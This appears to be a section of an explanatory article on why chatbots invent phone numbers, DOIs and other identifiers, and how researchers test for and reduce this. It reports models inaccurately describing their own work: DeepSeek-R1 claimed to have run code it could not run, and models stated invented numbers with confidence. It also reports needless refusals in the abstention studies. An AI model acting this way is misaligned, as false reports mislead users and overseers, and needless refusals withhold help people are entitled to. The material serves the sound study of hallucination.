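The experiment also trained the model to judge ISBNs and never asked it to write one. The experiment supports the claim that a model can be as confident in a false identifier as in a true one, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot would produce a false one.

### How much a test rewards a guess

Both theorems explain why a model can't tell the right identifier from wrong ones, but not why a chatbot still guesses after post-training instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage admitting ignorance. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention always favours guessing, because a guess might be right and a wrong one loses no points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

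The *Nature* paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would choose o4-mini, the model that guesses more.

The argument is logically sound for any chance of success above zero, but the size of the reward depends on that chance:

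| A blind guess at | Chance of being right | Expected right answers from 4,326 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| a birthday | 1 in 365 | 12 |
| the last four digits of a phone number | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 |
| eight free digits | 1 in 100 million | 0.00004 |

Exam-style scoring gives a model an incentive to guess at identifiers it can partly work out, such as package names or gene symbols, but almost none to invent a long number. Twelve extra right answers would raise a SimpleQA score by about 0.3 percentage points, which might just affect a close ranking, while inventing eight-digit identifiers would not raise it detectably.

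A scoring rule that gives zero to both wrong answers and abstentions doesn't discourage invention. Some reinforcement learning methods sample several replies to each question and strengthen those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives 16 replies to a request for a phone number it has not memorised, inventing a number in 12 and abstaining in four. All 16 score zero, so none is above average and the model keeps whatever habit it had. A rule that penalised wrong answers would put the four abstentions above average, so training would strengthen them.

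This makes the incentive argument weaker for identifiers than for the questions in most benchmarks. The scoring helps explain why models continue to invent numbers, but the habit must have another origin.

### Where the habit could come from

The training text is one likely source of these guesses. Web pages that name a business and then print "Phone:" nearly always continue with a number, since a directory has no reason to print an entry saying that the number is unknown. A base model trained on such pages will supply a number about as often as the pages do, whether or not it has memorised the right one. In the Linardon study, GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the 35 nonexistent works in its reference lists, which fits this account.

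Raters who don't check facts may also encourage guessing. In much of post-training, people or other models compare replies, and training strengthens the ones they prefer. An invented phone number looks the same as a real one, so a rater who doesn't look it up will probably prefer a reply with a number to one that admits ignorance. An invented eight-digit number earns a point once in 100 million tries on an accurately graded exam, but it could earn the full reward every time from a rater who accepts any well-formed number. Even rare cases of careless rating would therefore give a model more incentive to guess than exams do.

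Some indirect evidence supports this. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which may mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Under the grading guide for another benchmark, WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. But these benchmarks test finished models, and none of this work measures how raters treat invented phone numbers during training.

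A model may also guess because training rewards it for directly answering easier questions, such as those about the capitals of countries, which chatbots rarely get wrong. If this makes the model more likely to answer factual questions in general, it may also give a phone number for a clinic when it has not learned the number. Choosing models by accuracy could have the same effect, because a model that answers more readily gains points on questions it can partly work out, but may also invent identifiers more readily.

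Example answers written by people could also encourage a model to guess. If a person looks up a number and puts it in an example, the model learns to give numbers it has not memorised. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

These explanations are compatible, and comparing a base model with the chatbot built from it would help separate them. A researcher could ask both for the phone numbers of invented businesses, which have no correct number. If the base model supplied a number as often as the chatbot, the training text would be enough to explain the guessing. If the chatbot supplied one more often, post-training must have added to it. Varying the number of digits left to guess would show whether the chatbot guesses less when a guess is less likely to succeed, as it should if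 exam scoring were the main cause.

### False statements that training reinforces

Post-training can also teach a model particular falsehoods. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning often rewards the whole text if the final answer is right. A false statement in the reasoning then receives the same reward as the correct answer.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models memorise false statements from reasoning that led to a correct answer. They trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, one of trivia and one about articles and short books. GPT-4.1-mini picked out the false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood among four options. Atmakuru and Goyal then compared how often the model chose the falsehood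 before and after the training step that rewarded it.

After training, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often. They chose similar falsehoods about questions not used in training 0.17 points more often. They also became more likely to generate the rewarded falsehoods as text, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format.

On the trivia questions, models memorised mistaken statements about as strongly when they corrected them later in their reasoning as when they left them standing. The memorisation was generally strongest for the hardest questions, probably because the training method gives a larger boost to a correct answer when few of the model's attempts succeed. It lasted through a second round of training, and a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point reduced it by only about half a point.

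The study also found that models became less willing to reject the falsehoods after the training step, choosing "none of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the right answer. There was no consistent change for falsehoods about questions outside the training set. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding answers makes a model more willing to answer everything. However, the main training run was a single pass through a few thousand questions, far less training than a commercial chatbot receives.

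Atmakuru and Goyal did not test identifiers. A rise of about five points on a four-option question also requires much less learning than memorising a phone number, since choosing among four options takes at most two bits and eight free digits take 26.6. But a reasoning chain can easily contain a made-up DOI or web address and still reach a correct answer, and training would reward that string along with the rest of the chain. If a model learned to repeat the invented identifier, it would be harder to tell from a memorised one.

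## Telling a memorised identifier from an invented one

Between August and October 2026, at least eight strangers called or messaged a Spanish engineer because they thought his number belonged to a business. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, identifies him only as Fernando, aged 39. The first, a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash model gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others asked about a gynaecological laser treatment, a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and a car wash. Where Fernando could trace the number to a chatbot, it was usually Gemini Flash. The exception was ChatGPT, which had given the number as a restaurant's to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

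According to Elia (2026), in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular*, Fernando received so many calls that he began to doubt that the models were hallucinating his number. He has had it since 2021 and suspects that a business used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the chatbots retrieve numbers that web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may instead generate the number without taking it from a business record. The models' errors need not be evenly spread, so they can produce some numbers more often than others. Nobody has established the cause. The cause matters to Fernando because asking a website to delete his number can help only if a website is the source.

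### Why even guessing can't explain the calls

Most Spanish mobile numbers begin with 6 and have eight more digits, so there are 100 million possibilities. If models chose those eight digits uniformly at random, roughly 40 million people would have to contact invented numbers before at least one number was likely to be contacted by eight of them. That is most of Spain's population, so random guessing is not a plausible explanation for eight people contacting the same number.

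Uneven guessing could lead eight people to Fernando's number. If 100,000 people contacted numbers that Gemini had invented for Spanish businesses in those three months, and the model produced his number once in every 12,500 inventions, eight of them would reach him. For that, the model would need to give each of his eight digits a probability of about 31%, instead of the 10% it would have under even guessing.

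The explanation from old web pages is weak for a different reason, because a single previous owner is unlikely to have been a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. But one number could have appeared on many businesses' pages if it belonged to a web designer, a directory or a booking service. ChatGPT's involvement supports the web page explanation, since two companies' models can learn from or look up the same page, but the only evidence of that involvement is one reply.

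The most direct test would be to search the web and its archives for the number in every common format. Pages from before 2021 that list it for several businesses would largely settle the question. A tester could also turn off web search and ask Gemini Flash for the phone numbers of Spanish businesses that don't exist. If Fernando's number appeared, that would show the model can produce it without a page about the business. But at a rate of one in 12,500, the tester would need about 37,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it once, so a few hundred requests without a match would be very weak evidence that the model can't produce it this way.

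### The numbers that models prefer

Several studies have found that models choosing numbers freely pick some far more often than others. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 statistical distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed all 15 tests. For the simplest task, picking an evenly distributed number between 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the answers would have to shift on average to match the target. A true random source would score about 0.01, and a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Eight of the 11 models scored between 0.15 and 0.20.

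The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, where each number could depend on the earlier ones. A person who asks a chatbot for one phone number in a new chat doesn't get that advantage.

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 requests for a random number to six models in seven languages. Favourite numbers persisted even at a high temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance, but they changed with the model and the language. This makes it harder to attribute Fernando's Russian caller to a favourite number, because ChatGPT's reply contained Cyrillic text and the other known requests were apparently in Spanish.

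Part of the preference for certain digits comes from the training text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that models produce too many small digits, which are also more common than large ones in ordinary text. Post-training seems to add to the bias. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), base models chose numbers more evenly, while models trained to be assistants often favoured 7, as people do.

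Models can also repeat whole strings, which could send eight callers to the same person when a preference for one digit would not by itself. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the security company Irregular, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same 16-character password in 18 of 50 new chats, and in two of ten further requests at the highest temperature Claude allows. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had their own patterns, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords started with the letter v.

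Irregular also found that GPT-5.2 gave the digit 2 a probability of 99.7% at the fifteenth character of one of its passwords. A model can therefore assign a probability close to 100% to a character in a string that it is making up, so a high probability is poor evidence of memorisation. Guo and Li's theorem on limited memory leads to the same conclusion.

None of these studies tested requests for the phone number of a named business. The name, town and trade in such a request also affect the digits, so the number a model gives most often might differ for each business. The studies make it plausible that a model would keep inventing Fernando's number, but they don't show that it did.

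### Three kinds of memorisation

The competing explanation requires a model to have stored the number. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, distinguish three kinds of memorisation by what it takes to bring the identifier out:

- **Verbatim:** the model completes the identifier when given the text that came immediately before it in the training data.
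- **Associative:** the model produces the identifier from its owner's name or another fact about the owner, in a newly written prompt.
- **Extractable:** the identifier appears in response to a general request, such as "please list some phone numbers".

Someone who asks a chatbot for a clinic's number relies on the model's associative memorisation. A model may have memorised the number verbatim and still fail to give it, because the user's question doesn't resemble the page where the number appeared. If the models had memorised Fernando's number, the memorisation would be closest to the extractable kind, since they gave the number in response to requests about businesses that had nothing to do with him.

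### Completing numbers from their original pages

Most research measures verbatim memorisation, which is the easiest kind to test if the training data are public. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models, using its training corpus, the Pile. They checked possible identifiers by hand and kept 483 that were genuine email addresses, US phone numbers or IP addresses. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each identifier and had it continue the text by choosing the most probable token at every step.

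The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the identifiers exactly. The smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Identifier | Number tested | Completed by Pythia-6.9B | Completed by Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 42 (19.6%) | 5 (2.3%) |
| IP address | 127 | 18 (14.2%) | 6 (4.7%) |
| US phone number without +1 | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 1 (1.6%) |
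| US phone number with +1 | 81 | 4 (4.9%) | 1 (1.2%) |

The headline figure therefore mostly reflects email and IP addresses. The largest model completed six of 142 phone numbers (4.2%), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 9%. A model with 410 million parameters completed five. Subramani and colleagues conclude that phone numbers are hard for models to memorise and that size makes little difference, but these counts are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The models got the area code right about five times as often as the whole number.

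Some of these completions may not be memorised, since a model can often work out an email address from a name printed before it. Subramani and colleagues did not control for such cues, whereas Luo and colleagues made them the focus of their study.

### How much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues give each prompt a cue score. They remove spaces and punctuation, find the longest unbroken run of characters that the identifier shares with the prompt, and divide its length by the length of the identifier:

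cue score = length of the longest common substring ÷ length of the identifier.

Suppose a page lists a fax number, 020 7946 0018, just before the phone number, 020 7946 0019. The first ten of their eleven digits match, so the cue score is 10/11, or 0.91. A model that copies the fax number and changes the last digit has a fair chance of getting the phone number right without having memorised it.

The study tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from their public training corpus, drawn from pages in 32 languages. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 118 phone numbers, or 0.23%. The average cue score was 0.85 for those numbers and 0.18 for the ones it got wrong. For an eleven-digit number, a score of 0.18 means the prompt contained only two consecutive digits of it. Half of the 118 correct completions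 were on French pages, where many numbers were nearly identical to others nearby.

The exceptions included the one English phone number the model completed, which had a cue score of 0.20, and the one Swedish number, which had a score of 0.33. These two are the best candidates for real memorisation because the prompt revealed so little of them.

The test of associative memorisation is more relevant to chatbot users. Luo and colleagues gave the models the names of nearly 49,000 people in prompts such as "The phone of [name] is". The largest model produced no correct phone numbers. When the prompt also included the person's email address, the model produced 12 correct numbers across three wordings, all for Russian entries in which the email address contained the phone number's digits.

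The study also prompted the models for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone. Of the numbers the largest model wrote, 2,074 (0.28%) were real. None was among the 118 it had completed from the original pages. A model that gives a number in one setting may therefore never give it in another.

A high cue score doesn't rule out memorisation, since the model may also have stored the number that the prompt nearly gives away. Stronger evidence comes from 16,826 examples that were not in the training data, on which the models succeeded about as often as on training examples with similar cue scores. Success on a prompt full of cues is therefore almost no evidence that the model had seen the identifier.

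### How far the two studies disagree

The headline figures, 13.6% and 0.23%, differ by a factor of about 60, but they cover different identifiers. For phone numbers alone, the rates are 4.2% and 0.23%, which differ by a factor of 18.

Cues and the choice of pages could each explain part of the remaining gap. Luo and colleagues kept only phone numbers they could link to one named person and an email address. Subramani and colleagues accepted any genuine US or Canadian number, which could include company lines that appear on many pages. Calculating cue scores for the six phone numbers that Pythia completed would take very little work and would show how much of the gap comes from cues.

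Subramani and colleagues recommend aggressively filtering personal information out of training data, while Luo and colleagues argue that earlier research has substantially overestimated the privacy risk. Both found, however, that these models rarely complete a phone number even when given the text that preceded it in training. If one of these models gives a phone number in reply to an ordinary question, it has probably made the number up.

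That conclusion carries over only partly to current chatbots. The tested models are small and old, had no post-training as assistants and could not search the web. Larger Pythia models completed many more email addresses, so today's much larger models have probably memorised more identifiers of every kind. Outsiders can't measure how many, because the companies that train these models keep their training data secret.

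The largest recent open model with a comparable test is OLMo 3 32B. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the output of this model and two smaller ones with each model's whole pretraining corpus. At most 0.03% of replies to ordinary sentences were copies of at least 50 tokens of training text, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of replies to the openings of training documents. Tests like those of Subramani and colleagues may therefore overstate how often a model recalls identifiers in normal use.

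In three of the four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with no prompt as they did when given document openings. Most of this text occurs many times, such as software licences, code and templates. The study did not examine phone numbers, but its results suggest that models are most likely to reproduce those in standard text on thousands of pages, such as a national helpline number in a website footer.

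### Testing a suspicious identifier

If an identifier is correct, it is usually easy to tell where it came from. A model has almost no chance of guessing eight free digits, so if web search was off and the prompt contained no cues, it must have memorised them. Wrong identifiers are harder to diagnose, because the model may have invented them or attached a memorised identifier to the wrong name. Five checks help distinguish these two cases.

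The tester should first check whether the chatbot searched the web. Developer interfaces can record each search, and chat apps often show citations. If the number appears on a page that the chatbot read, it was probably copied, and the page may be outdated or false. If it appears on none of them, the model supplied at least some of the digits. Asking again with search off can help, but a number that reappears could still be memorised or invented.

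As in the WhatsApp case, the chatbot's own explanation of where a number came from is not reliable evidence. In Coronado-Blázquez's tests, DeepSeek-R1 could not run code, yet in more than 60% of samples its written reasoning proposed generating the random number with Python. Many of those samples included a false claim that the program had been run, along with its supposed result.

The second check is to repeat the question in new chats with search off. Numbers that differ between chats strongly suggest invention. The same number every time is weaker evidence of memorisation, because models also repeat invented strings, such as Claude's password and the package names in the study by Spracklen and colleagues. To judge how weak that evidence is, the tester needs to ask the same question about businesses that don't exist.

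Suppose a model gives the same answer in all five chats for 95% of memorised numbers and 30% of invented ones. Five matching answers then multiply the odds that a number was memorised rather than invented by about three. If the answers vary, the odds that it was invented are multiplied by 14.

Changing the name in the question tests whether the number is tied to a particular business. The tester can ask about the same business in another town, a competitor and a business that doesn't exist. If the model gives the same number for all of them, it has not linked that number to any one business, as seems to have happened with Fernando's. It may still have memorised the digits from a page about something else. If the numbers share an area code but have different endings, the model has probably learned the local format and made up the rest. A number that appears for only one business is consistent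 with memorisation but doesn't prove it, since a model can also repeat the same invented number whenever it is given a particular name.

For the fourth check, the tester removes cues from the prompt, including fax numbers, other extensions, area codes and anything from earlier in the chat. If the model still gives the same number, it did not copy the digits from the prompt. If it no longer gives the number, it may have worked it out from the cues, or it may have needed the original wording to recall it. Luo and colleagues' score helps to find cues but misses some because it counts only the longest unbroken match. A prompt that has the first half of a number in one place and the second half in another scores about 0.5, even though it contains every digit.

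The last check is to search the training data, which is possible only for open models such as Pythia and OLMo. SimpleTrace, a program released by Barmina and colleagues, searches an indexed corpus and retrieves documents that contain an exact match, so the tester must try the number with and without spaces, hyphens and the country code. If the number appears beside the name in the question, the model probably learned it there. If it appears only beside other names, the model may have attached a memorised number to the wrong business or invented one that happened to be in the data. If it doesn't appear at all, the model almost certainly invented it, provided the index also covers the post-training text.

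For a closed model, the tester can only search the public web, where finding nothing is weaker evidence that the model invented the identifier, because the page may have disappeared since training. A match can also be misleading, because people publish what models write. Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of passwords generated by Claude and Gemini and found dozens of matches, including test code and setup instructions. If a page that lists the number is newer than the model, its author may have got the number from a chatbot, so the tester should check the page's date.

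## Getting a model to decline when it does not know

Chatbots without web search sometimes decline to give a phone number. Studies of small open models and of one Claude model suggest that this depends heavily on whether the model recognises the name in the question. But a model can recognise a company's name without having memorised its phone number, so it can invent a number for a well-known company.

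### How a familiar name triggers an answer

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal activity into separate features, and looked for features that respond to only one of the two groups. One feature became active at names such as LeBron James, and another at made-up or misspelt names such as "Michael Joordan".

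The team changed the strength of these features while a chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the two-billion-parameter model declined almost every time, and it even declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

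Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The name Michael Batkin did not activate the familiar-name features, and the model declined to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated those features, it named a sport, apparently at random.

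This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. These are case studies of a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal range, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

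A well-known company's phone number presents the same problem. The company's name appears all over the web, so the model recognises it, and that recognition can suppress the default refusal whether or not the model has memorised the number. Names can be far more common in text than their identifiers, as Hier and colleagues found for medical terms.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and accuracy separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random famous name higher than a random invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the largest model answered correctly every time for only 19 of the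 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none.

The Polish models also made almost no use of the signal, declining only twice in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The prompt asked for one sentence on who the person was, which may have discouraged declining. But the result shows that a model can internally distinguish an invented name from a real one and still describe the invented person.

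Newer models can also mistake an invented name for a familiar one. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of made-up names.

How often a model declines also varies with the kind of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 3,000 questions about made-up people, companies and places, covering 15 kinds of fact. For some kinds, such as the country a landmark is in, a single linear formula takes the model's internal representation of the subject close to that of the answer. The formula works less well for others, such as the name of a company's chief executive. The better it worked, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

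Phone numbers were not among the 15 kinds of fact. If the pattern extends to them, models will probably decline to give a number more readily than a country, because nothing about a business's name predicts the digits. GPT-4o seemed to contradict this in the Linardon study by supplying DOIs for nearly all the works it had made up, but it had already written a title before each DOI, so it had in effect decided to answer. An instruction to decline may therefore work better if the model has to decide about each identifier separately.

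### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and calculated

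margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of a token on the list.

If the margin is zero or more, the model is set to answer. This prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

A model's layers consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on the most promising of these parts. The gate leaves a part's output unchanged when set to 1 and removes it when set to 0. They trained only the gates, not the model, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice from the same point, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all.

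Nguyen and colleagues called a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Together, these parts form the circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's heads and MLPs. The commitment-promoting parts tend to be in earlier layers. They conclude that models often answer because the push towards declining comes late and is too weak.

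The label "abstention-promoting" is looser than it sounds. Training closes a gate if the part raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the paper's own worked example is a part that pushes towards answering on both. The better evidence that these parts favour declining comes from an experiment in which the researchers multiplied the parts' outputs:

| Outputs multiplied by | Qwen 3.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Average of ten models |
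|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 38.0% | 43.3% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 40.9% | 19.7% |
| 100 | 38.0% | 31.7% | 26.5% |

The percentages are false commitments (FC), the paper's term for the share of unanswerable questions that the model is set to answer. They leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, so they are not rates of wrong answers. Tripling the outputs cut false commitments by more than half in Qwen 4B but hardly at all in Gemma 4B. Multiplying the outputs by 100 returned most of the models roughly to their starting rates. A model rescales its internal signal at each layer, so one very large output leaves the rest with little effect.

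Tripling also raised the average share of answerable questions that the models were set to decline from 32.0% to 41.5%, an increase almost as large as the drop in false commitments. If one question in ten were unanswerable, tripling would prevent about 10 unsupported answers per 1,000 questions and cause about 86 needless refusals.

The circuit was more useful as a source of information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's outputs whether the model should answer. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and it cut needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging from the published averages, false commitments fell only from about 30% to 25%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions.

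This is only indirect evidence about phone numbers. The unanswerable questions either have no known answer or come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. One of them asks whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, and the model's "yes" counted as an error. A question about a clinic's phone number does have a correct answer, but the model may not have memorised it. A classifier trained on open research questions may not detect that the model doesn't know the number.

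### Making an error cost more than declining

Exams that give nothing for both a wrong answer and an abstention never reward declining. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should instead state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

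p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0, so the model should decline. At 95%, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should answer. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 3 points for t = 0.75, although the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for t = 0.75.

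For an identifier that the model can only guess, almost any penalty for wrong answers is enough to make declining the better choice. A blind guess at the last four digits of a phone number has an expected score of −0.9998 even at t = 0.5. The threshold matters more for identifiers that the model can partly work out. With an email pattern that is right for 80% of a company's staff, the model should answer at t = 0.75 and decline at t = 0.9.

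Under this rule, with t = 0.5, OpenAI's o4-mini would average below −0.5 points per question on SimpleQA, because it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. A program that always declined would score zero.

The rule doesn't automatically favour models that decline often. In the test of biomedical references by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but invented a larger share of the references it did give. If any real paper counts as a right answer, their approximate scores per request are:

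| Threshold | Cost of an error | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.54 | −0.30 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 therefore lost many points by declining, and declining did not make its remaining answers more reliable. At t = 0.9, both models would have scored higher by declining every request.

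### A crisis line and a shop

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong number does. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect this harm, but they consider it impractical to set one for every use, so they prefer to state a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A developer building a helpline directory or a shopping assistant has a narrower task and can estimate the harm.

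The developer also needs to count the cost of declining, which the scoring rule sets at zero. Suppose a right number is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c and no number costs d. The model should then answer if its chance of being right is greater than

(c − d)/(c + 1).

For a crisis line, the penalty for a wrong number might be 99 points, since the caller may not try again. If declining had no penalty, the threshold for answering would be 0.99. But leaving someone in crisis without any number is also harmful. If the penalty for that is 20 points, the threshold falls to 0.79, and the model should give a number even when there is a one in five chance that it is wrong.

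A better solution is to make declining less harmful. The model can say that it doesn't know the local line and give the national emergency number, which it has almost certainly memorised, if the user's country is clear. This brings d close to zero and returns the threshold to about 0.99.

A wrong number for a shop usually wastes a minute of the caller's time. If the penalty for that is 1 point, the threshold is 0.5. The call also disturbs whoever answers, and people such as Fernando get many such calls. If the total penalty is 4 points, the threshold is 0.8. Declining does little harm because most users can find the number on the shop's website. The point values are illustrative, but a shop's number probably needs a threshold well above 0.5, and a crisis line's number an even higher one.

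### Telling the model to decline

The simplest method is to instruct the model to give an identifier only if it is sure of it. The blank DOIs in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* suggest that instructions can have some effect. But DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Kalai even though the prompt contained such an instruction.

An instruction like this works only if the model can tell what it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had got every fact wrong about. The false recognitions in *When the Text Is Silent* suggest that newer models have the same weakness.

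Other wording in the prompt can also undermine the instruction to decline. A request for "just the number" discourages the model from saying it does not know, and a form with a compulsory phone field prevents it from doing so. A developer can add "not known" as an allowed value and ask the model to consider it separately for each identifier. The model can then give a clinic's name and street without supplying a phone number.

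Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt makes the instruction testable. A tester can ask for the same 500 phone numbers at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and compare the replies with an answer key. If the model follows the instruction, it should decline more often as the threshold rises, and fewer than one in ten of the numbers it gives at 0.9 should be wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to report a percentage, which users might find odd in an ordinary reply.

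### Asking several times and comparing

Another method is to generate several replies and give the identifier only if they agree. This is easier for identifiers than for most answers, because a program can compare the characters and doesn't have to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Brzezinka tested agreement across five replies. Agreement separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, much worse than the classifier that used the models' internal activity. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones about famous athletes was 0.87 at best. This second test is more relevant to phone numbers, since people often ask about businesses that the model recognises. Generating five replies also takes about five times as much computation as generating one.

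Checking whether a model's answers agree across repeated runs does not catch an invented identifier that the model repeats each time. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, some invented package names came up in every run. An agreement check would accept those names, and more runs would do little to help.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that all five replies agree for 95% of memorised numbers and 30% of invented ones, and that half of a model's numbers are invented. If the system gives a number only when all five replies match, 24% of the numbers it gives will still be wrong. That is much better than 50%, but still far too high for a crisis line.

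Changing the wording between requests may catch more errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right when someone rephrases the question from those that recur however it is phrased. Rephrasing can expose the first kind because the replies disagree. But if the model firmly associates an invented number with a business's name, it may give that number every time.

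### Reading the model's confidence

A developer can also use the model's token probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer. For a phone number, the developer can multiply the probabilities of the free digits, leaving out a prefix such as 07 because the model will be almost certain of it even when it does not know the number. If eight free digits have a probability of 99% each, the product is 92%, but at 31% each it is less than 1 in 10,000, and the system should withhold the number.

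This catches invented numbers only when the probability is spread over several digits. A model can assign high probability to a string it has made up, as GPT-5.2 did for part of its password, and a threshold on the product can't separate such strings from memorised numbers. Many chat services don't show token probabilities, so users generally can't apply the method themselves.

The model's internal activity may contain more information than the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues compared several methods on their three sets of questions. Averaged over the ten models, the AUROC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions was:

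| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | agreement in meaning across ten replies | 0.53 |
| Multi-LLM | feedback from other models | 0.67 |
| Margin alone | token scores before the reply begins | 0.78 |
| HaMI | internal activity across the reply | 0.84 |
| Circuit classifier | outputs of the commit-abstain circuit | 0.86 |

Agreement does barely better than guessing, but the test probably underrates it, because a model that declines in the same way ten times has perfect agreement, which this method counts as confidence. The two best methods also had an advantage because they were trained on questions from the same three sets. On two sets it was not trained on, the circuit classifier still beat the margin for every model, although the margin was already right for more than 80% of questions on one of them.

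These methods are less reliable at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that could do this in an older Gemma model, leaving out the questions the model had declined. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. It also responded to news reports saying that the cause of a fire was under investigation, so it may represent undisclosed information in general. Brzezinka's classifier reached 0.93 at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes in the largest Polish model, but its results were inconsistent across models and grading methods.

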